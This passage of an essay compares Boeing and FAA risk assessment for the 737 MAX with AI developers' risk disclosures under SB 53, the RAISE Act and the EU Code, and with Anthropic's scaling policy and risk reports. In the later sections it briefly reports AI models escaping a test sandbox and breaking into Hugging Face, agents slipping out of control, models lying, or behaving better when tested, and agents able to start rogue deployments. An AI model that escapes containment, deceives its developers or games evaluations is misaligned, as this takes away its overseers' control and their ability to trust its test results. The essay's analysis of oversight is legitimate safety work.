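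Boeing had some evidence that a crew might not respond in time. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, describes a simulator session in late 2012 in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing mentioned the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but found no record of having told the FAA. The MAX's chief project engineer said he learned of it in 2020, while preparing for his interview with the committee.

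One slow response was a good reason to test more crews, because a single case can't show how often crews would fail. If one crew in ten were too slow, a trial with 20 crews would have an 88% chance of including at least one failure. The Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had not simulated a false high reading that triggered MCAS. Such a reading also sets off other warnings, including one that shakes the control column. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect the pilots.

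Boeing and the FAA also treated MCAS as part of an older system. The FAA told the House committee that MCAS belonged to the Speed Trim System, which earlier 737s had, so there had been "no certification of MCAS" as such. The MAX was an amendment to a design the FAA had first certified in 1967, and for amended designs the agency concentrates on what has changed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from NASA and several countries' regulators, objected that MCAS used the stabiliser in a way the regulations had never anticipated.

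Boeing then made MCAS more powerful. It had designed the software for tight, high-speed turns and limited it to moving the stabiliser 0.6 degrees. During flight tests, Boeing extended it to slow flight near a stall and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times as much. At 0.27 degrees a second, the stabiliser could now move for about nine seconds instead of two.

In December 2018 Boeing told the FAA how it had assessed this change. Its engineers had finished analyzing single and multiple failures before the change, and Boeing had decided that they did not need to repeat the analysis. The hazard table still contained the earlier limits. Boeing had also judged repeated activations to be no worse than a single activation.

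Boeing concluded that none of this had violated the certification process. The FAA reviewed the same history in early 2019 and also found no violations, according to the House committee. Both reached this conclusion after a fatal crash, even though they saw that important analysis was missing. This strongly supports the premise that people can check documents more easily than risks. The case differs from the normalisation of deviance at NASA, where officials kept loosening their criteria, because at Boeing the criteria stayed the same while the aircraft changed.

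### Company employees who act for the regulator

The FAA does not have enough staff to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some manufacturers' employees, who remain on their company's payroll, to approve work on its behalf. The FAA sets the standards and makes the final decisions, but it told the House committee that it delegates about 94% of the analysis and testing in between. Much of that work is routine, such as checking a new seating layout.

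About 45 FAA employees oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees with this authority. The FAA responded that its staff supervise Boeing's system for managing those employees, not each employee individually. That is a reasonable way to oversee routine work, but the FAA then depends on Boeing to point out what is unusual.

MCAS shows the weakness of this arrangement. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA at first kept the right to review MCAS itself, then gave final approval back to Boeing late in the process (Insurance Journal, 2020). The inspector general also found that the FAA's certification engineers reviewed MCAS in detail only after the Lion Air crash. Some of them had never before seen a full picture of how it worked. According to Courthouse News, FAA staff involved in the flight tests had known about the changes to MCAS, but nobody told the engineers responsible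 for certifying the aircraft.

The international review concluded that if the FAA had been involved in certifying MCAS, Boeing would probably have made the design safer. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that the review also found too few FAA specialists on the project and signs of "undue pressures" on some Boeing employees who acted for the agency. In a later audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General found that Boeing's structure still did not ensure these employees were independent enough.

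An employee in this position faces the same pressure as the analyst whose manager expects a low estimate. Rating a failure as catastrophic could mean a new design, more tests and a later delivery date, and the employee's colleagues would have to do the work. The FAA could have reduced this pressure by keeping the decision about MCAS for itself, as it had first planned.

### An estimate of 15 more crashes

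In early November 2018, just over a week after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to handle a runaway stabiliser. The directive left out the name MCAS because it wasn't in the pilots' manuals and the agency thought a new name might confuse pilots. The FAA also decided that Boeing would have to change the design, and expected the new software by July 2019.

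Meanwhile, Boeing's safety board was reconsidering its own rating after the crash. On 6 November it put the problem in a category called "other". On 15 November it decided that the probability of losing an aircraft this way was more than one in a billion per flight, which made the problem a safety issue for the whole aircraft.

FAA staff then estimated the risk of letting the MAX keep flying, using the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, the agency's standard method for problems in aircraft already in service. They assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to respond properly to an unwanted MCAS activation. They projected that, without a fix, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have 15.4 fatal accidents over its life, killing about 2,900 people. The House committee gives the fleet's life as 30 years, whereas Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes*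 (2019) gives 45.

If every failure to respond caused a crash, the projection implies about 1,540 unwanted activations, and crews would handle all but 15 of them. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet would fly 432 million hours. That works out to one crash every 28 million hours, about 36 times the rate the rules permit for a catastrophic failure.

Even so, the FAA concluded on its form that "fleet risk is sufficiently low to allow continued operations" until airlines had the new software. That conclusion had some basis, because most of the 15 crashes lay decades ahead, when the fleet would be far larger. On the same assumptions, the risk is about one crash per 9,350 aircraft-years. An average of 400 aircraft flying for the seven months until July 2019 would accumulate 233 aircraft-years, which gives a 2.5% chance of another crash. An official might have found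 that risk acceptable, but passengers probably would not have.

The result depended almost entirely on the assumption about pilots, as this rough calculation shows.

| Share of crews who fail to respond properly | Crashes over the fleet's life without a fix | Chance of at least one crash before July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the FAA's assumption) | 15 | 2.5% |
| 10% | 154 | 22% |
| 50% | 770 | 71% |

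The FAA already had some evidence against a 1% crew failure rate. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely, so one of the two known cases had ended in a crash. If only one crew in 100 failed, the chance of at least one failure in two cases would be about 2%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the FAA, which was studying the fault because of the crash and might not have heard of crews who had dealt with it easily. It still suggests that the analysis should have included a failure rate of 10% or 50%.

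The second crash came about three months after the analysis. Under the FAA's assumption, the chance of a crash that soon was about 1%, by the same rough calculation. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft in the five months between the crashes, and the FAA grounded the fleet only after the second one.

### Who saw the estimate

FAA staff presented the analysis to a review board at the agency's Seattle office three times between late November and early February. A Boeing safety representative attended each meeting as an observer. On 13 February 2019 the office's manager and the MAX's chief project engineer signed a repair schedule that staff had derived from the analysis, so the estimate helped set a deadline and had not become paperwork.

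The House committee asked the FAA which senior officials had known of the analysis, and the agency did not say. Ali Bahrami, the head of aviation safety, said he was "not familiar with the details" but believed his staff had followed the process correctly. The day after the office agreed the schedule, he briefed the committee's leaders, and the FAA described the Lion Air crash to them as a "one-off", which is hard to reconcile with the analysis's projection of 15 more crashes.

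FAA administrator Steve Dickson defended the decision not to ground the MAX, saying the agency had believed its emergency directive was enough, according to Aerospace America. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* reports that an FAA spokesman said such analyses tend to overstate risk because they take the most conservative approach. The analysis used a conservative assumption that everyone on board would die in a crash, but its assumption about how often crews would fail, which mattered much more, was not conservative.

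The FAA produced this number, discussed it with the manufacturer and kept the aircraft flying, whereas *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* and the other work on litigation suggest that an organisation would avoid or bury a number like this. The mistake was to rely twice on the same optimistic view of pilots. It had helped Boeing justify the hazard category, and it then made the risk of continued flying look small, so the second analysis could not expose the error in the first. An AI company would make the same mistake if it rated a model as safe because human reviewers would catch misuse, and then assumed after an incident that they would catch 99% of future cases.

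The inspector general later found that the FAA had followed its process for assessing risk after the crashes. According to Homeland Security Today, the agency had not updated the guidance for that process in more than ten years and had no usable figures on how pilots react. Flying's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems* describes a National Academies review that made 13 recommendations about the method and criticised the FAA for publishing its national guidance in only one handbook. Better guidance might help, but trials with ordinary crews would have done more to correct this estimate.

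### Boeing since the crashes

In 2020 Congress ordered an expert review of safety at Boeing, and the panel reported in February 2024. It examined the company's safety management system, a formal, company-wide process for finding and controlling hazards. The panel found that the system's procedures were complicated and kept changing, which confused employees, and that staff were often unaware of the measures Boeing used to track safety. AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’* summarises these findings.

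The panel also looked at the Boeing employees who act for the FAA. Boeing had reorganised their management, which reduced the opportunities to interfere with them. But managers could still retaliate through pay or the ranking that decides who is laid off first.

The panel's review was nearly finished when, on 5 January 2024, a plug covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Investigators found that four bolts were missing after repair work at Boeing's factory. In June 2025 the NTSB recommended that Boeing make sure its employees know when they must document their work, and that everyone in the company understand its safety plan as well as its executives do (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Boeing needed records in this case because an inspector cannot check a repair that nobody has written down.

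The FAA stopped Boeing from expanding MAX production and gave it 90 days to produce a plan for improving quality. *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (DOT Office of Inspector General, October 2024) concluded that the agency's own processes for finding and fixing production problems were not effective.

The DOT Office of Inspector General also examined how the FAA's review board handled two bird strikes in 2023 that let oil mist and fumes into MAX aircraft. *FAA Followed Its Policy When Responding to Fume Events* found that the agency had complied with its policy but that the board might have left some issues unaddressed. The FAA accepted the recommendations and defended the board's process as effective.

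In 2021, Boeing avoided prosecution over the two crashes by reaching a settlement with the Justice Department. After the 2024 accident, the department investigated whether Boeing had broken the settlement's terms (Fortune, 2024). A federal judge dismissed the criminal case in November 2025 at the department's request.

### Money, expertise or an ordinary mistake

The House committee's staff put much of the blame on commercial pressure. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure and a "culture of concealment" among the main factors in the committee's report. The former president of the American Airlines pilots' union testified that Boeing wanted the MAX to feel like earlier 737s so airlines would spend less on training. A catastrophic rating would have threatened that plan. So would the test pilot's slow response, which the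 committee thought should have led to more training. This is good evidence of a motive, but it doesn't show that the engineers who chose the category acted on it.

The international panel found that the FAA knew too little about what MCAS did to assess it properly, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). This lack of knowledge explains the certification better than it explains the FAA's later conduct. By February 2019 the agency's engineers had reviewed MCAS in detail, and the agency still let the aircraft fly. The engineers lacked data on pilots, which more software specialists would not have supplied.

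Boeing may also have made an ordinary engineering mistake. The FAA says the assumptions about pilot response times were common across the industry, so another manufacturer might have chosen the same category. John Cox, an accident investigator for 33 years, told the committee that blaming one or two organisations was "inaccurate and misguided". He listed maintenance, pilot performance and the airline's regulator among the causes of the Lion Air crash, which he called the most complex accident he had seen.

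The original rating seems best explained by an ordinary mistake, but that does not explain why it lasted so long. Boeing could have corrected it after the simulator session in 2012 or when it made MCAS four times as powerful. The FAA could have questioned the same assumption after the first crash. Commercial pressure probably made Boeing staff less willing to revisit the rating, and the FAA had delegated the approval that would have given its own engineers a reason to ask about it. As Boeing and the FAA read the rules, nobody had to reconsider the category when the design changed. Requiring this would have helped whichever explanation is right, because it would not have depended on an employee's courage or on the regulator already suspecting a problem.

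## What AI developers are required to write, and how much of it is quantified

Aviation regulators gave Boeing a numerical limit for each category of failure, but AI developers have no equivalent. As of December 2026, the laws that apply to them require documents about catastrophic risk, and some require companies to do what their documents promise. None requires a company to state the probability of a catastrophe as a number.

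### California defines the harm and leaves out the probability

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition quantifies the harm but sets no threshold for its probability, so a company that privately puts the risk at 1% a year has to decide for itself whether that is "material".

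A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards and its use of outside assessors. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, so they are probably where an honest numerical estimate of risk would do a company the least damage. The exemption also means outsiders can't tell whether any company has included one.

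SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow its own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue. The company writes the framework itself, and a specific promise exposes it to more legal risk than a vague one.

An early dispute about this duty was about the wording of OpenAI's framework. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity, its first model to get that rating, although the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the rating triggered safeguards against deception and sabotage that OpenAI had not put in place. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI rejected this reading of its framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The argument did not depend on how likely the model was to cause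 harm. The lesson a company's lawyers draw from it could be to write more clearly or to promise less.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which is the closest it comes to requiring accuracy. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. A company that sincerely and reasonably estimated a risk at 1% would therefore be safe even if the true figure were 10%, but a company that believed 5% and published 0.5% would break the law, and an internal email could prove it. The attorney general would have a much harder case if the company had published "low" instead, so the ban gives companies a small extra reason to prefer words to numbers.

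The penalty is too small to make underreporting unprofitable. In the earlier invented example, reporting 0.4% instead of 1% saved a company $150 million on average. Even a guaranteed $1 million fine would leave $149 million of that saving.

### Incidents that the state does not hear about

Near misses are the best available check on an estimate of a rare harm, but SB 53 requires companies to report very few of them. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Most kinds of incident count only if somebody has died or been injured, or a catastrophe has happened. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, which counts if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

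In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident to the state, partly because of the exclusion for tests. That reading of the exclusion is debatable, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke an escape. But nobody died, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

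California sued OpenAI in November under the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. It also states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A count like this could refute a company's claim that its test environments almost never fail, but only if one also knows how many tests it ran. The state learned of the figure through an investigation and accuses OpenAI of withholding the details.

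### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe their practices "in detail" and to report incidents within 72 hours. The regulator must agree to any alternative schedule for summaries of internal use, whereas in California the developer chooses the schedule. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also add reporting requirements. That power looks broad enough for the office to require developers to report probabilities, though the act does not mention them.

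The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks. These companies can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework. The Code requires risk estimates, but Ziosi and colleagues pointed out that a one-word score is enough.

| Duty | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) |
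|---|---|---|---|
| To have a document | Published framework, a report with each new model, summaries on internal use | Framework supplied to the AI Office | Same as California, but in more detail |
| To follow it | Yes, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Signatories commit to implementing it | Yes, with penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| To be accurate | No materially false or misleading statements, unless reasonable and in good faith | The AI Act allows fines for misleading information | Same as California |
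| To estimate probability | No | An estimate, which may be a single word | No, though the regulator can add reporting duties |

The European Commission has much stronger powers than either state. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. If the company in the invented example had a turnover of $10 billion, the largest fine would be $300 million. Understating the risk would then no longer be profitable if the Commission had at least an even chance of proving it. Proving it would still be difficult, because the Commission cannot observe the probability of a catastrophe, even by rerunning the company's tests.

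### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

These laws leave most of the content to the companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI scored twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion and published all 780 scores with supporting quotations and their reasoning, so a company can dispute any of them.

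Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

A company's risk tolerance is the most risk it will accept, and SaferAI wants companies to express it as a probability and a severity. All twelve companies scored below 25% on this, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. A company that states no tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it accepts, but outsiders can't see it or notice when it loosens. NASA's reviewers loosened their criteria for years even though the original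 standard was on file, and similar loosening would be even harder to detect at an AI company with no stated tolerance.

Risk identification, the area with the lowest median score, includes risk modelling, which SaferAI itself did for cyberattacks. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody has yet listed.

Estimates may be missing because companies don't know how to make them or because they don't want to. Lack of know-how may explain the missing probabilities, since even the best practices combined reach only 39% in risk analysis, which suggests that nobody in the industry has worked out how to do it well. But it can't explain the low governance scores. Companies know how to appoint a risk officer or involve internal auditors, who could insist on estimates, and some have done such things, yet the median governance score is 20% and seven of the twelve companies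 scored zero on internal audit.

SaferAI acknowledges that a framework may not reflect what a company does, that the study scored whether commitments were present and not how good they were, and that scoring involves judgement. A low-scoring company might do careful work that it has never described, while a company at the median could triple its score by copying the best passages from its competitors, without running any new tests. In California it would then have to comply with what it had copied, which might deter it from copying the more specific passages. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which SaferAI found throughout the frameworks, lower a company's score in the study but make a violation very hard to prove.

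### How five companies express their thresholds

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) depends less on the wording of frameworks. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic received a B− for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The panel concluded that frameworks had become fuller but had "weak teeth", and that some lacked quantitative thresholds.

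| Company | How it expresses thresholds | What the Index recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Descriptions in words of what a model could do | Quantitative thresholds tied to risk |
| OpenAI | Named levels such as "High", defined by what a model would help people do | Measurable thresholds that outsiders can enforce |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels", described in words | Measurable thresholds in tiers of risk |
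| Meta | Levels of risk, based on how far a model would help someone cause a catastrophe (2025 framework) | Measurable thresholds in tiers of risk |
| xAI | Some numerical limits on test scores (2025 framework) | Broader tests, and thresholds that trigger binding safeguards |

xAI, the company with numerical limits, has the lowest grade of the five. According to the Index, it has no procedure that connects a breached threshold to a decision about releasing a model. Its thresholds would therefore fail the first test for decay, because crossing one doesn't have to change anything.

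### What a test score says about harm

A numerical limit can provide little information about risk. Under its August 2025 framework, xAI would release a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, so a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. MASK is a public test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressured to lie.

To turn that score into a risk estimate, the company would need to know how often the model has a reason to lie about something important, how many lies its monitors miss, and how often a missed lie leads to severe harm. The figures below are invented.

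| | Favourable assumptions | Unfavourable assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Important occasions to lie in a year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Lies, at a rate of 49% | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| Share of lies that monitors miss | 1% | 10% |
| Undetected lies | 49 | 490 |
| Chance that an undetected lie causes severe harm | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of severe harm in a year | 0.5% | 39% |

The same passing score is compatible with a risk of 0.5% or 39%. The model might also recognise the test and behave better during it than elsewhere.

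A threshold tied to risk, as the Index recommends for Anthropic, would start with the risk the company will accept. Suppose that is a 0.1% chance of severe harm a year. The model could then lie on up to 10% of important occasions under the favourable assumptions, but only 0.1% under the unfavourable ones. An honest company would have to publish that hundredfold range or choose the stricter limit, and it would need evidence about its monitors to narrow the range. This is much more work than picking a round number on an existing test.

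A limit on a test score is easier to check than a word like "acceptable", because anyone with access to the model can test whether the company has broken it. But OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, which is about how much a model helps novices, comes closer to describing a danger, even though it sets no numerical limit. Replacing it with a score on a virology exam would make the threshold easier to check but less informative about harm.

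### One document for the law and another for the company

Anthropic has separate documents for legal compliance and for its own policy. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic says it will use this framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulations. Its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and describes what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law.

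Keeping the voluntary policy separate from the legal one may allow the voluntary policy to be more candid. If they were the same document, each ambitious promise the company broke could bring a $1 million penalty, and lawyers would have good reason to remove the promises the company was least sure of keeping. Anthropic has published its risk reports under the voluntary policy, and they go well beyond the summaries SB 53 requires.

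This protection is only partial, because California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers a developer's statements wherever they appear. The lawsuit against OpenAI also shows that the state may use a company's internal policies against it under other laws. The separation therefore protects promises about future conduct better than estimates of risk, and a frank estimate would be no safer in a voluntary report than in a compliance document.

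A critic could argue that Anthropic has created the paperwork that Power describes, a document whose main purpose is to satisfy a regulator. The legally binding commitments are in that document, and the ambitious ones are in a voluntary policy that the company can weaken when it likes. Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments as competition intensified. The law requires a company that materially changes its legal framework to publish a justification within 30 days, but that duty may not extend to a voluntary policy. In the third version of its voluntary policy, Anthropic retreated from its commitment to pause development, and the Future of Life Institute's panel criticised it for doing so. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes, so the retreat was not secret, but the law did not prevent it.

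Both arguments seem partly right. Anthropic has used its freedom both to publish more than the law requires and to promise less than it once did. If the company kept using its voluntary policy to decide what to release, the compliance framework would do little harm as paperwork. One could check whether it does so by looking at which document executives cite when they delay a model, and at whether new safety staff spend their time on tests or on keeping the two documents consistent.

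### The case for not requiring numbers

There is a reasonable case for disclosure laws that leave out probabilities. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that governments may entrench bad methods if they make rules too early and leave people unprotected if they make them too late. They see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence before setting standards. Companies choose their own methods and disclose the results, and the government checks their claims.

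The bank studies support this caution. German banks' default estimates were too low when they determined how much capital the banks had to hold, and AI developers have far less data than those banks had. If a law required AI developers to state a probability next year, most would probably produce one, and many would choose a figure in line with their competitors'. Regulators could easily compare these figures but would have little reason to trust them.

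Thresholds without probabilities can also change decisions. In August 2026 OpenAI found that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused some internal work on the model until security was stronger, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

SB 53 is weakest on verification. A committee of the California State Assembly called the bill a "very light-touch approach" built on transparency. Another Assembly analysis describes an earlier version that would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the enacted law does not require them. Those audits would have assessed whether companies followed their own protocols, so a company with a poor protocol could have passed by following it.

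California may go further. In November 2026 state officials recommended baseline standards set by the state, mandatory independent testing throughout a model's development, and wider incident reporting, none of which is law yet. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also describes two newly signed acts. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors who check AI systems for compliance with state law, and SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the systems' safety and risk. The SB 813 assessments will be harder to do and to standardise than compliance audits, but they are more likely to identify a dangerous model whose documents are all in order.

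OpenAI asked California in August to require monitoring of models during training and testing, after lobbying against SB 53 the year before. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might be necessary but might also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that could not afford to comply. SB 53's revenue floor of $500 million limits the disadvantage to smaller companies, as long as legislators keep it.

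Monitoring would also produce the counts SB 53 does not collect. A law could require companies to report how many tests they ran, how many times a model escaped, and how long staff took to notice, using definitions the state sets and keeps fixed. Companies could still undercount, but an escape leaves logs and sometimes a victim, as it did at Hugging Face. With these counts, regulators could compare a company's claims about its safeguards with its record long before anyone could test its estimate of catastrophic risk.

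## How AI developers' own risk assessments have fared

Because the law lets developers choose their own methods, the best evidence of decay is what they have published and what happened afterwards. The four tests are whether a result could have changed a decision, whether it changed with the evidence, whether a critic could use it to show that someone was wrong, and whether the people in charge used it. This section covers Anthropic most because it has published the most. That also means more of its mistakes are public, so counting known mistakes is a poor way to compare companies.

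### A threshold that could have stopped the company

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy implied that the company would pause development if a model crossed a capability threshold before the required safeguards were ready. So a finding about a model's abilities could have changed one of Anthropic's most expensive decisions.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, wrote that February that this had put the company's risk assessment under "distortive pressures", including enormous pressure to find that models lacked the abilities that would put them past the next thresholds. At those thresholds, Anthropic would have had to protect its models from state-backed hackers, and he saw no plausible way to do so in time without pausing development or slowing it drastically. Declaring that a model had crossed one could have done the company great damage and, in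 his view, the public little good. He had felt the pressure himself, though he didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

This is unusually direct support for the premise that honest estimates create problems for those who hold them. Karnofsky wanted to replace the old policy, so he had reason to stress its faults, but he was also admitting something unflattering about his employer. His view that no unreasonable call resulted is weaker evidence, because each call can look reasonable even when the estimates are biased overall. The German banks' estimates were too low across thousands of loans, and nobody could have seen that from a single loan.

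Pressure to avoid a pause could influence assessments more easily when the evidence was unclear. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after much more work, including a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls the range where neither case can be made a "grey zone". In that zone, two honest assessors could disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a finding that it had not would spare the company a pause.

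Karnofsky also describes documents that changed what staff did. He believes Anthropic made its models much harder to trick into helping with weapons because the policy had made this a public goal. The company then published a report on those safeguards. When staff later discussed changing one, someone often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next version of the report.

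### A report without a trigger

Version 3 of the policy dropped the implied commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Version 3 also introduced a public list of safety goals and the risk reports, which are due every three to six months.

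Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they were at first mostly negative about the change but became more positive as they studied it. Their main objection is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Admitting such risks in a report would also cause much less alarm than a pause. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Other companies might copy the weaker commitments without copying the reports.

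Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's old commitment had an escape clause if competitors failed to match it. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and used the clause, but that would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little to the risk from other companies' models. They thought it better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to keep a promise it would not follow. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* reports a harsher view from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at a research group critical of the industry, who thought Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

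The change makes honest reporting easier but weakens the report. In the earlier invented example, a company gained by understating a risk because the true figure would have delayed a launch. If no figure can delay a launch, the company has much less reason to understate the risk, but the report fails the first test unless executives choose to act on it. Karnofsky predicted that staff would find it easier to be honest in reports with no excessive consequences attached. If he was right, Anthropic should have rated its risks more frankly after February 2026.

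### Sixteen members of staff

The first report under the new policy appeared the same month and rated four threats in words.

| Threat | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models in important positions | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research that speeds up technology dangerously | Very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

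None of the ratings came with a probability. On automated research, Anthropic wrote that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood. That was fair to admit, but readers would have learned more from the range of its staff's estimates.

The "very low" rating for automated research depended on the claim that Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best model, was far from being able to do the work of the company's researchers. Tests no longer showed this clearly. The designer of one set of research tasks had judged that a score below 0.6 would show that a model was not as good as an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. It scored close to the maximum on most tasks in another set. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, and reported that none of them thought better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

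METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw the questions in Anthropic's staff survey. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 45%, so even a unanimous result could not have supported a rating of "very low". The survey's title also named the threshold that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

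Five of the 16 had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR found that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as negative.

METR had no reason to think anyone had put strong pressure on the five, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. Following up only the alarming answers can bias a survey even without pressure. Suppose four of 16 people believe a model meets a threshold and 12 don't, but a quarter of each group misreads the question and ticks the wrong box. Six people will then have answered that the model meets the threshold, three of them by mistake. If the company contacts only those six, it will correct their three mistakes but miss the person who mistakenly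 ticked "unlikely", so the final count will be three instead of four.

METR also objected to the reasoning, because ruling out full automation does not rule out the danger. AI could speed up progress enormously while people still chose the direction of research. METR concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested this and, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported the model automating a scientific field.

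The February report's rating was probably right, but the survey could hardly have shown it to be wrong. This is the report's most worrying feature. In its favour, the report gave enough detail for METR to find specific faults. Anthropic let METR publish them, although it could have vetoed the review, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the text. The review took from early March until late April. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

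### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's published ratings before July 2026 mainly concerned what its models could do. It had already treated one model as "High" in cybersecurity, its second most serious level, as a precaution. In May METR, an outside group, published a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that came closer to what happened next. As summarised in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), it found that the companies' agents in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which AI runs without the company's permission.

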